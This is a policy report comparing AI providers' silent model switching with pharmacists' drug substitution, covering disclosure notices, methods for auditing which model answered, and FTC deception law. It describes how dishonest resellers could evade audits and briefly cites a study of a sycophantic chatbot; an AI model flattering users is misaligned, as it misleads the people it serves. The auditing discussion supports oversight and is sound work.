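People can refuse a substitute only if they know about it. A pharmacist who substitutes a drug can tell the patient before handing it over, tell the patient or the doctor afterwards, or print the drug's name on the label. A stricter rule requires the pharmacist to fill the prescription as written unless the patient agrees to the switch. AI providers could do any of these things when they switch models, and research on drug substitution gives some idea of what each would cost.

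### What pharmacists have to tell people

Most American states require notice of a generic substitution, but few require consent. *Assessment of Variation in State Regulation of Generic Drug and Interchangeable Biologic* (2021) covers the laws in force on September 1, 2019. By then, 19 states required pharmacists to substitute generics, up from nine in 1979. Pharmacists had to notify the patient in 31 states and Washington, DC, regardless of what the packaging showed, and needed the patient's consent in seven states and Washington.

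Notice and consent rules differ mainly in what happens when the patient says nothing. The patient gets the generic drug under a notice rule and the brand-name drug under a consent rule.

Florida requires notice before the pharmacist delivers the prescription. The Florida Administrative Code's *Duty of Pharmacist to Inform Regarding Drug Substitution* adds that the notice must come at "a meaningful time", so that the person can make an informed choice and refuse "without undue inconvenience". A pharmacist who mentions the generic only after bagging it and taking the money has probably given notice too late. The rule lets pharmacists use their professional judgment about how to tell the person. Router operators have no comparable professional duty, so a rule for AI would need to be more specific about the wording.

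Pharmacists in California must name the dispensed drug on the label, so a patient can find the name weeks later or show it to another doctor. For biological drugs, the pharmacist must also record the product's name and manufacturer within five days of dispensing, in a system that the prescriber can read. The law presumes that this entry notifies the prescriber, even if the prescriber never opens it. The pharmacist must tell the patient as well.

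Most states are stricter about biological drugs than about ordinary generics. *State Substitution Laws and Uptake of an Interchangeable Insulin Biosimilar* (Kwon, Sarpatwari and Dusetzina, 2025) examined the 2021 laws of 48 states and found that 43 required pharmacists to notify patients when dispensing a biosimilar, and 21 required the label to state the substitution in words such as "substituted for". Those words are useful because a label with only the new drug's name doesn't tell a patient that the doctor prescribed something else.

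### What notice costs

Patients in states that require notice or consent for generic substitution are slightly less likely to receive a generic. *State Laws and Generic Substitution in the Year After New Generic Competition* (2022) covers 502,763 insured patients who started one of 34 drugs in 2017 or 2018, soon after generic competition began. In states with these requirements, 81.1 percent received a generic, compared with 82.9 percent elsewhere.

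After adjusting for patients' demographic and clinical characteristics, the researchers found that the odds of receiving a generic were 11 percent lower in the states with these rules (odds ratio 0.89). The two raw percentages give almost the same ratio, so measured differences between patients explain very little of the gap.

The states may still differ in other ways. Doctors in one state may favor brand-name drugs more, or its insurers may charge patients less for them, and a comparison of states over a single period can't separate those influences from the law's effect. The study also groups notice with consent, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from notice alone. *Determinants of generic drug substitution in the United States*, by Segal, Onasanya and colleagues, used insurance claims from one week in 2013 and found that consent laws were "largely inconsequential" in eight drug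 classes where generic use was low.

*The effects of state‐level pharmacist regulations on generic substitution of prescription drugs* (Song and Barthold, 2018) isolates the law's effect better by comparing states that changed their rules with states that didn't. Suppose brand purchases fall by 5 percentage points in a state that changes its law, and by 2 points over the same period in the other states. Song and Barthold would attribute the remaining 3 points to the law, assuming that purchases would otherwise have fallen equally in both. They found that laws letting pharmacists presume consent made patients 3.2 points less likely to buy the brand. Laws requiring substitution had little effect, and they think pharmacists' profit motives explain the difference.

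A pharmacist who presumes consent can still tell the patient about the switch. Song and Barthold's figure is therefore an estimate of how much is lost by waiting for the patient to agree, and less may be lost by only giving notice.

Kwon and colleagues examined rules on notifying doctors and patients separately when they studied the launch of an interchangeable insulin. Its market share reached 15.7 percent in states with looser substitution laws and 8.9 percent in states with stricter ones. Rules requiring pharmacists to notify the doctor within five days were associated with uptake 8.2 percentage points lower. Rules on notifying the patient were associated with uptake 3.5 points lower, but only five states lacked such a rule, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

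If those estimates are right, much of the cost of notice may come from the pharmacist's extra work. A router already has the name of the model it chose, so displaying it costs the provider almost nothing. The remaining cost comes from how people react, but refusing a substitute is clearly wasteful only when the substitute is as good. The FDA has established this for generics, but nobody has done so for most pairs of AI models, so a user who turns down the substitute may be making a sensible choice.

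### Can knowing about a switch make it worse?

Patients who expect a new drug to cause problems may feel worse after a switch, even if it works as well as the old one. This is the nocebo effect, the negative counterpart of the placebo effect. If it is strong, notice could harm people whom a silent switch would not have harmed.

The main evidence comes from comparing open-label biosimilar studies, in which patients know which drug they are taking, with double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor their doctors know. *The role of the Nocebo effect in the use of biosimilars* cites a meta-analysis in which 15 percent of patients stopped taking the drug in 21 open-label studies, compared with 7 percent in two double-blind trials. If the nocebo effect explained the whole gap, knowing about the switch would make about 8 more patients in every 100 stop taking the drug.

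It probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Trials select their patients differently and follow them more closely than ordinary clinics do. In a clinic, patients and doctors may also blame the new drug for symptoms that would have appeared anyway. *The Psychological Risks Associated With the Non-medical Switch From Biologics to Biosimilars* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to confirm a nocebo effect for biosimilars.

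Individual switching programs have had mixed results. In *A single‐centre analysis of a biosimilar switching programme for adalimumab*, reports of adverse events seemed to rise after a gastroenterology unit moved patients to a biosimilar of adalimumab, although disease scores and laboratory measures did not change. The reports seemed to depend partly on how anxious patients were about their health. But after British Columbia made patients switch from the original infliximab, *Outcomes of a mandatory non-medical switch of infliximab to a biosimilar* found no significant difference at one year in adverse events or in how many patients stayed on treatment. That study had only 99 patients in its comparison group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

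Withholding notice does not necessarily prevent the problem, since patients can notice a change. *The Nocebo Effect* describes a thyroid drug in New Zealand whose maker moved production to another country in 2007. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the tablets' color, size, markings and taste changed. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. Some patients may have reacted to the new inactive ingredients, but that could hardly explain so large an increase.

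An explanation may help more than a name on a label. *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments* reviews an experiment in which some participants watched a video correcting common beliefs about generic drugs before taking ibuprofen. They reported an average of 1.18 side effects, compared with 2.57 in the control group, and the video helped with both branded and generic tablets. The reviewers rated this evidence low quality. In another experiment, changing the label from branded to generic made no significant difference to side effects.

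### Do labels change how people rate an AI model?

A label that ranks a model may lower people's opinion of its answers. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two models, one labeled with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. When participants saw only the stars, 4.7 percent chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3 percent when they were also told that it used less energy.

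Klesel and Messer then compared the 173 people who had seen the energy grades. Those who chose the three-star model gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33 and a quality score of 5.00, compared with 6.00 and 5.33 for the five-star model. They call this a placebo effect because both labels referred to the same model. However, the participants chose their own labels. People willing to accept a weaker model to save energy may have been less enthusiastic about AI to begin with, and only random assignment could rule that out.

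Labels that only state a fact seem to change people's opinions less than labels that warn of a problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees too readily. A label saying only that they were talking to AI did not significantly change their opinion of it. A label that warned about sycophancy and its effects slightly lowered their rating of the answers, by 0.14 standard deviations.

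*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a plain AI label on a chatbot that argued for a policy. Participants who saw the label rated the chatbot about as warm and as manipulative as other participants did, and it persuaded them just as well, even though 97.8 percent of them remembered the label afterwards. The effect of a false label can also fade once people have done the task. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a mouse-pointing task when they thought AI was helping, but their ratings after the task were no higher.

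A notice that names the model and gives a reason is therefore unlikely to make most people think less of a good answer. The evidence is indirect, because no one in these experiments was told that they had not received the model they picked. Being told that could annoy people however the notice is worded.

Providers should not omit bad news about quality just because it lowers ratings. The lower scores in Klesel and Messer's experiment were a mistake only because the two models were identical. If the served model is worse at tax questions, people asking about tax should trust it less. A provider should describe quality only for the kinds of task on which it has tested both models. It should avoid star ratings and names like "lite", which lower expectations for every task.

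### Where to put the notice

Providers have four main places to put the information:

| Design | When people see it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement in the terms or a help page | Before any switch, if they read it | Explains the policy in full | Doesn't identify the affected answers |
| Banner in the chat | When the model changes | Hard to miss, with room for a reason and a choice | Tiresome if switches are frequent |
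| Label on each answer | Whenever they read the answer | Stays with the answer in the chat | Easy to overlook, and lost when someone copies the text |
| Field for developers | When their software reads the response | Software can act on it | The developer's customers never see it |

General statements are often vague. OpenAI told users in October 2026 that after they reached a limit on reasoning, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". The statement doesn't name the model, and users must work out for themselves whether a switch has happened. Even a precise help page can't replace a notice, because the substitute model may depend on the request. Anthropic says Fable models fall back to Opus 5 on biology questions but to the older Opus 4.8 on offensive cybersecurity.

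A label helps only if people can find it. In August 2025, ChatGPT began letting users see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*.

Labels can also contradict each other. In a forum thread, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, LyraHalewick described selecting GPT-5.5 Thinking and seeing GPT-5.4 Thinking named under every reply. The user's exported data showed the same mismatch between the selected model and the "resolved" model. Another user found that the phone app showed 5.5 for a message while the website showed 5.4 for the same message. The labels eventually returned to normal, but nobody in the thread explained whether the model or only the label had been wrong. A label that named both the selected and the resolved model, and was the same on every device,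 would at least have made the mismatch clear on the first day.

Developers can get much more detail. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's responses at the model's launch showed which model had answered, where one model took over from another, and how many tokens each had used.

After one fallback, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the substitute, and those responses lack the marker because no switch occurs within them. Software that looked only for the marker would count one substituted answer where there might have been ten. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend checking the usage record for every response. They also show that a developer can give the substitute different settings, such as reasoning turned off, so a complete notice to developers would list the settings along with the model.

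### A short model notice

A useful notice names the model that answered, gives the reason for the switch and any effect on the price, and offers a choice. For a subscriber whose question to Fable 5.2 triggered a safety check, it could read:

> Opus 5 wrote this answer instead of Fable 5.2 because a safety check flagged your question as biology. Your subscription price is the same. You can edit the question and try again, or turn off automatic switching in Settings.

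In a notice, "instead of" shows that one model has replaced another, as "substituted for" does for drugs on a label. The reason can be a broad category, but it should distinguish between safety, cost and a shortage of capacity, because people would respond differently to each. They might reword a question if the switch was for safety, wait if capacity was short, or look for another provider if the company was saving money. A reason such as "to give you the best experience" would not help them choose among these responses.

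The notice should include the price because billing rules change. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a safety check blocked before any output. By September it charged for such blocks in biology and two other categories, so a developer relying on the June rules would have misjudged the bill.

Any choice the notice offers has to work. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same safety check again, because the original question is still in the conversation. It is therefore better for the notice to suggest editing the question than switching back.

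### A casual chat

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber on the $200 plan has used up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro and asks for a limerick about a colleague's retirement. The same notice becomes:

> GPT-5.6 Thinking wrote this answer because you have reached your weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. Your subscription price is the same. GPT-6 Pro will be available again on Monday.

The notice can appear below the limerick. A subscriber who dislikes the result has lost only a few seconds and can wait until Monday, so asking for consent first would be more trouble than the switch. After the first notice, each reply needs only a short label. If the subscriber had let ChatGPT choose the model, the label alone would be enough.

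### A medical question

Now suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. The provider's large model is overloaded, so its small model answers. This person may close the app and take a tablet as soon as they have read the reply, so a notice at the bottom could come too late. It should appear above the answer:

> Our small model wrote this answer because the large one is overloaded. In our tests, the small model made more mistakes than the large one on questions about drugs. Your price is the same. You can wait for the large model or ask a pharmacist.

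The second sentence should appear only if it is true. If the provider has tested both models on drug questions and found no meaningful difference, it could say so, which might prevent some needless distrust. If it has not tested them, it should admit that.

Asking for consent is easier to justify here than for the limerick, since a wrong answer could cause serious bleeding and many people could wait. But a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets should not have to click through a question about models. Users could instead use a setting to decide in advance whether medical questions may go to a substitute model. The provider would still give emergency advice immediately.

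If the question comes through a clinic's software, the developer needs a field in the response showing that a backup model answered, so that it can fix the problem. The nurse and any doctor who opens the record months later need a line on the summary itself, such as "written by a backup model". California has a similar rule for biological drugs, with an entry for the prescriber and a separate notice for the patient.

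### An agent that makes thousands of calls

Suppose a drug company's agent reads scientific papers overnight and makes 5,000 separate calls to Fable 5.2. Safety checks block 50 of them as biology, and Opus 5 answers those instead. Nobody is awake to read a banner, so each response needs fields for the requested model, the served model, the reason and the charge. The company's software can add them up and give its staff one notice in the morning:

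> Safety checks flagged 50 of 5,000 calls as biology, so Opus 5 answered them instead of Fable 5.2. This added about $1 to the bill. The attached list shows which papers were affected.

The dollar comes from Anthropic's prices. If each call has 10,000 tokens of input and a 2,000-token answer, the blocked attempt and the answer from Opus together cost 18 cents without caching, 2 cents more than an answer from Fable. The list of papers matters more than the money, because the 50 flagged papers probably include the ones on toxicology and drug design, which the company may care about most.

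The count of model switches has to include every part of the system, including subagents, the smaller agents that large agents often hand work to. When a safety check blocks a subagent, only that subagent moves to the substitute model, so a summary based on the main agent's model would miss the switch.

The model's name should usually stay out of text that another AI model will grade. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored one another's writing with true and false labels. Claude's writing scored 60 percent under its own name and about 18 percent when labeled as Gemini's. A visible notice could therefore change the result when one agent checks another's work. A separate field avoids this because the developer's program can read it without passing it to the grader.

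Asking for consent at each of the 50 blocks would leave the job waiting until morning, so the company should decide beforehand which calls may continue on another model. A call that summarizes a paper can continue, since someone can redo the summary the next day. A call that orders chemicals or deletes records should stop, because by the time anyone reads the notice it will be too late to refuse.

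## How anyone can check which model answered

When a notice names the model that answered, the user has to take the provider's word for it. The provider may get the name wrong through a software fault, or lie to save money, and the user sees the same label either way. Rivals have little reason to investigate, so a disclosure rule needs some other way to catch false labels.

### Why asking the model proves little

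Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it, because a language model has no built-in way to look up its own name. Its answer comes from its training and from any instructions the company places before the user's message, and either can make the answer wrong.

When Tian used DeepSeek's own service to ask DeepSeek V4.1 Flash which model it was, it answered ChatGPT in 64 percent of fresh conversations. A customer could easily have mistaken that for proof that the model had been switched. A customer could just as easily miss a real switch, because every substitute claimed to be the model the customer had ordered when Tian added the kind of instruction a dishonest reseller might use.

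Even a truthful reply may not identify the exact model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open-weight models who they were, 500 times each. The models gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about their size or precision, they were right less than 5 percent of the time. A provider could therefore replace a large model with a small one from the same family without changing the reply.

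In a forum thread titled *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, Cursor denied ever replacing a model that a user had picked. It said that all of Anthropic's models are called Claude, and that the newer ones had learned about an older one from their training data. Users who called Anthropic's service directly had also received unreliable answers, according to Cursor. A wrong name is therefore poor evidence that Cursor switched models, though this doesn't prove that it never did.

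### The Perplexity complaints

Perplexity, an AI search company, lets paying subscribers choose among models from several developers. In November 2025, subscribers complained that answers labeled Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking were coming from cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2 Flash. According to remio's *The Perplexity Scam*, a hostile post on a software company's blog, they checked with their browsers' developer tools, which show the data that passes between a web page and the company's servers, and found a field called "display_model" that didn't match the model they had selected. *Perplexity Model Watcher* (MaxScorpy, 2025) provides a script that compares this field with another, "user_selected_model", and glows red if they differ.

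According to remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied to the complaints by saying that the company deliberately used fallback models when demand for a model peaked, when the chosen model returned an error, or to prevent fraud after prolonged heavy use. He said the bug was that the icon below the answer named the wrong model. He also said the company had fixed the icon and would try out banners to make switches clearer.

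The data and Srinivas's statement together show that Perplexity sometimes served one model under another's name, but not how often or why the icon was wrong. Subscribers alleged that Perplexity was deliberately cutting costs, and some remarked that its bugs always seemed to save it money. Haiku cost about a third as much as Sonnet, so the company had a motive. But a smaller model is the natural fallback when a large one is busy, so an honest mistake would also have saved money. Some subscribers said the answers had become less coherent, but this is weaker evidence because people who suspect a switch may judge answers more harshly.

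Subscribers could make this check only because Perplexity's servers sent the browser the name of the model that answered. If Perplexity had withheld that name, or if the name had been wrong like the icon, subscribers could not have learned from the traffic which model answered.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A statistical test can check a provider without relying on any name it supplies. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, which is available for open-weight models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many answers instead of looking for an exact match. Cai and colleagues tried a method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin had introduced in 2024, which works roughly as follows:

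1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 random passages from Wikipedia in several languages.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt from the trusted copy and from the service, using the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Add the average count for two trusted answers to the average for two service answers, then subtract twice the average for one of each. The result is the gap.
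5. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles and calculate the gap again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
6. Flag the service if at most 5 percent of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one.

Suppose two trusted answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two service answers also match at 20, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 17. The gap is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17), or 6. If the service were running the same model, mixed pairs would match about as often as the others, and the gap would be close to zero. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a gap of at least 6, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

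The 5 percent cutoff limits false alarms in each test, but they add up over repeated tests. An auditor who tested an honest service every month would have about a 46 percent chance of wrongly flagging it at least once in a year. A single flag therefore justifies testing again or asking for records, but it doesn't prove fraud.

### What defeats these tests

Rounding a model's weights is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than chance. In earlier work, the same approach had distinguished different models with about 98 percent accuracy. Benchmark scores were little help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on the MMLU exam at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits.

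A switch is also harder to detect when the provider sends only some requests to a different model. The comparison test could detect 8-bit copies of some larger models when the copy answered every request, but it did no better than chance when the copy answered only 20 percent of them. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Tests can also wrongly accuse honest hosts of substituting a model, because hosts run the same model in different ways. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to their own copies of two models and to commercial hosts, removing the randomness by having the models always choose the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software, so a test that treated every difference as a substitution would have flagged every host they tested.

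Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for these differences. An honest host's settings, such as a higher temperature (more randomness in the choice of words), tend to make all its answers a little more surprising to the trusted copy. A substitute that answers only some requests adds a few answers that are very surprising. The test therefore has five steps:

1. Send the host 200 ordinary prompts and collect one answer to each.
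2. Have the trusted copy calculate how much more surprising each answer is than its own answers would typically be, measured in standard deviations.
3. Adjust the assumed temperature until these scores average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
5. Flag the host if the count is higher than honest settings normally produce.

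In an audit of two models, a host using its default settings for Qwen3.8-27B would be flagged if more than 5 of its 200 answers were surprising.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from real services. These services included 26 honest endpoints, each one host's version of one of the two models. The test wrongly flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9 percent of audits. Mei and colleagues also simulated hosts that sent 10 percent of requests to a substitute. The test caught at least 69 percent of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught none of them in the main comparisons. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees plus a few minutes on a graphics processor, so a customer with the right skills could afford to run one every week.

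The test rarely detected a switch to the previous release of the same model when that release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers. It caught at most 7 percent of these cases, even when a quarter of requests were switched. An audit could therefore easily miss a host that kept serving the previous release under the new name. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, the test also flagged a host that adds its own instructions to every request, although the host documents this openly.

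### Long conversations

A dishonest reseller could serve the real model at the start of a conversation and switch later. Tian tested this with eight-turn conversations in which a substitute took over after the fourth turn. Later turns cost the most because the customer's software resends the whole conversation every turn, and the switch saved 52 to 61 percent of the bill.

A model that takes over partway through a conversation is harder to identify because it picks up the first model's style. A classifier identified 97 percent of DeepSeek's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72 percent when it had taken over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, the rate fell from 87 to 54 percent. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised Haiku's rate only to 62 percent.

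Long conversations can also cause an audit to flag a service that is running the model it claims to run. Some auditors ask a model for random numbers, since each model picks certain numbers more often than others. When Tian asked Gemma for a random digit, it usually answered 3 in fresh conversations and 7 in long ones. An auditor who had collected the reference answers in fresh conversations would have wrongly flagged the real Gemma in every long conversation, and the real Sonnet in 28 percent of them. A reseller could also detect such questions and send them to the real model. A simple classifier trained on several kinds of test question recognized 98 percent of them.

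Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the model's official service several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones by how typical it is. With four official replies, an honest reseller's reply has a 1 in 5 chance of being the least typical, so a single turn is weak evidence. The chance of being the least typical four turns in a row is 1 in 625. After four turns, LINEUP caught 81 percent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of honest sessions. The 16 official replies, four for each turn, cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

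### Closed models

LINEUP can check a reseller of Claude against Anthropic's official service, but it can't check Anthropic itself. The makers of closed models keep the weights private, so if ChatGPT or the Claude app mislabeled an answer, an outsider would have no trusted copy to compare it with. A subscriber could compare the app with the same company's service for developers, but the app adds its own instructions and tools, and the company controls both. Comparing this month's answers with last month's can reveal a change, but a provider that had legitimately pointed an alias to a different model would produce the same result.

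More checks are possible when the provider cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. A trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of words, and a small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can then count the words to check which model wrote a summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the summary. The final answer carries no watermark, so a provider could have the expensive model write the summary and a cheap one write the answer.

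### Route receipts

Providers already know which model answered, so a simpler approach is to make them record it. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt", a short record attached to each answer. His draft requires the receipt to include the time, whether the model's name was an alias or pinned, whether a fallback occurred, whether a safety system intervened, the general region where the provider processed the request, and whether the answer was complete. The receipt must also list anything the provider has withheld and explain why. An ordinary user might see only a label such as "fallback used", while an auditor would see almost everything.

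The draft lets a receipt omit the requested model, the served model, the service tier, the reasoning effort and any tools used. A disclosure rule should require receipts to name both models, because otherwise a receipt could record a fallback without naming either.

Schmalbach gives the invented example of a legal software company whose contract summary omits an important exception. The receipt rules out a fallback or a change of service tier, but it shows that the alias pointed to a version dated April 18, not the March 2 version the company had tested. The engineers still have to find the fault, but they can start with the change of version.

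None of the platforms in his April 2026 survey offered a complete receipt, though most documented parts of one:

| Platform | Documented record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Service tier, web searches | Version behind an alias, most fallbacks |
| Anthropic | Service tier, web searches | Exact version, full path of a fallback |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, model its router chose | Region for each request |
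| Google | Type of model name, routing settings | Model or route actually used |
| Microsoft Foundry | Router modes, retirement notices | Any record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Model used after a fallback | Single combined record |

Schmalbach surveyed documentation and did not test the services, so a platform may have recorded more than the table shows. Some platforms have since improved their records. By November, Anthropic also gave developers the category of the refusal in its record of each fallback. Customers can use such records in their own tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains how the institute's testing software, Inspect, logs the requested and served models so that a tester can list every result that a fallback affected.

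A receipt is the provider's own statement, and a dishonest reseller can forge it. Receipts are better for catching mistakes, such as the one that two mismatched fields revealed at Perplexity. They also make lying riskier, because a false receipt is a specific written claim that a court or regulator can check against other evidence.

### Signed evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation makes a receipt much harder to forge, because the chip signs part of it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

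1. The provider loads the model's weights and the software that runs them into the sealed area.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of what was loaded, a short code that changes if even one bit changes.
3. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one for the requested model.
5. The customer sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area, so the provider can't divert it to another model.

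Checking the hash would catch a rounded copy as easily as a different model, since either would change the hash. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the sealed area reduced total output by about 3 percent and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16 percent. That slowdown seems tolerable, but the largest models run across many chips, and the experiment did not test that setup.

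Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and anyone who extracted a signing key could forge an attestation. It also requires the provider's cooperation and a published hash. If the model is closed and no independent party has examined its file, the hash shows only that the provider is running the same file as before. Attestation also doesn't show whether a router had a good reason to choose that model.

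### Records that providers could keep

Patients can't tell who made a white tablet by looking at it, and nobody expects them to test it. Pharmacies keep records of what they buy and dispense, and state boards can inspect those records. Suppose a pharmacy started the month with no stock of a brand-name drug, bought 400 tablets and recorded dispensing 1,000. An inspector would know from the records that something was wrong, without testing any tablets.

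The same arithmetic works for AI, including closed models. If a provider's labels credit a large model with 10 billion tokens in a month, but the servers running that model produced only 7 billion, the provider has 3 billion to explain. An inspector could make this comparison if providers kept a few kinds of records:

- for each answer, the requested and served models, the time, the reason for any switch, the price and the label the user saw
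- for each model name, a dated history of the versions and precisions behind it, with the hash of each set of weights
- for each router, dated copies of its rules, which inspectors could see but the public could not
- for each model, daily totals of the tokens its servers produced

The records for individual answers would be the largest, but a company that handles a billion requests a day could easily store them. At 300 bytes per record, a billion answers a day would take up about 330 terabytes over three years, the period for which California makes pharmacies keep records of deliberately false labels.

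Providers can record which model answered without storing the text of the conversation. To remember which model took over after a fallback, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation and the model's name for about an hour, and does not store the text for this purpose. If providers kept such hashes longer, a customer who had saved a disputed conversation could match it to the provider's record.

Providers could also keep a sealed copy of each model for about a year after retiring it. An independent auditor could then run tests like API-TAIL on the provider's premises, using the sealed copy as the trusted reference that closed models otherwise lack. The auditor should collect the answers through ordinary paid accounts, using ordinary questions, so that the provider can't give the auditor special treatment.

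A provider could falsify its logs, but it would have to make the receipts, bills and server totals agree. The larger obstacle is that routers have no regulator to inspect them the way a pharmacy board inspects pharmacies. A big customer can write a right of inspection into its contract, but a subscriber paying $20 a month can't, and would need a regulator to inspect on their behalf. Small developers who build on another company's model don't run the servers, so they would only need to keep the receipts they receive and pass on the model's name.

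## What US consumer protection law requires

No US law seems to regulate model routing in the way state laws regulate drug substitution, specifying when pharmacists may replace a brand-name drug and, in most states, what they must tell the patient. A subscriber who gets the wrong model therefore has to rely on general rules against misleading and unfair business practices. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers who want to sue have to use state law.

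### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress that summarized decades of its own cases. It has to show three things:

1. A representation, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be likely to take it that way.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

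The FTC doesn't have to prove that a practice fooled anyone or that the company intended to deceive. A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it correctly. The FTC's policy statement on deception gives no percentage, but in a 1973 case about Firestone's tire advertisements, a federal appeals court thought misleading 10 or 15 percent of buyers would be enough.

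Companies are not liable for every misunderstanding, such as the FTC's example of a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Assuming that every answer in a free chat app comes from the company's best model may be a similar mistake, but expecting GPT-4o to answer after picking it from a menu is not.

When a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. Developers read technical documentation as part of their work, so clearly explaining an alias in that documentation should count for more than giving the same explanation in a help page for chat users.

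### When silence counts as deception

Sellers don't have to disclose everything a buyer might like to know. But leaving out a fact is deceptive when the seller's words or conduct create a false expectation that the fact would correct.

In a 1970s case, the car dealer Peacock Buick sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how earlier drivers had used them. The FTC held that this could mislead even without a false statement, because a buyer paying nearly full price would assume that the car had not been used in a way that lowered its value. A menu of named models creates a similar expectation. A user who selects GPT-4o will expect it to answer even if the provider never says so, because there is no other reason to offer the choice.

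The FTC is more careful about inferring what buyers expect when the expectation is less obvious. It dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska. Its staff thought buyers would take the goods for the handmade work of Native Alaskans but had no evidence of this, and the FTC wouldn't infer it from the goods' appearance alone.

### Why the terms of service may not help

Providers' terms of service often reserve the right to switch models, but that may not correct a misleading screen, because the FTC judges the overall impression a customer gets from the transaction. In a 1962 case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, the FTC agreed that very few readers would read a fine-print disclaimer. An accurate statement in a signed contract isn't necessarily enough either. Peacock Buick's sales contracts correctly stated that customers did not need credit life insurance to get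 a loan, but the FTC found that the sales staff had led some customers to ignore the warning.

Correcting a false impression later may also not be enough. A seller who attracts a customer with a misleading claim may have broken the law even if the customer learned the truth before paying.

Fine print is acceptable for minor points. The FTC allowed it in one advertisement as a "reasonable medium for disclosing a qualification of only limited relevance". By that standard, a provider could probably use its terms to disclose that it runs the same model in several data centers, but it could not safely rely on them to disclose that a different model from the one named in the menu may answer.

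### Would the customer care which model answered?

The FTC presumes that anything a seller states expressly is material. It usually presumes the same about information on a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost. A company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence. Where no presumption applies, the FTC can show that information is material with a survey, credible testimony, or the fact that a product with the disputed feature costs more than a similar one without it.

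Developers' prices are evidence that customers care which model they get. Anthropic charges four times as much per token for Fable 5.2 as for Sonnet 5.5, which would make little sense if customers didn't care. A flat subscription is a harder case because the fee doesn't change with the model, but if a plan costs more because it includes a stronger model, that higher price is also evidence.

A company's own marketing can also be evidence that a fact matters to buyers. The drug maker American Home Products had tried to set its painkillers apart from aspirin, so the FTC reasoned that buyers would care whether the products contained aspirin. AI companies name each new model and publish its test scores, so they would struggle to argue that customers don't care which model they get.

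Showing that the substitute was just as good doesn't help a company much either. The FTC takes customers' preferences as given and cites a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. Algoma Lumber*, about companies that sold yellow pine as "California white pine". The court held that "the public is entitled to get what it chooses", even if the choice comes from fashion or ignorance. So a subscriber who prefers GPT-4o's tone doesn't have to prove that GPT-4o is better.

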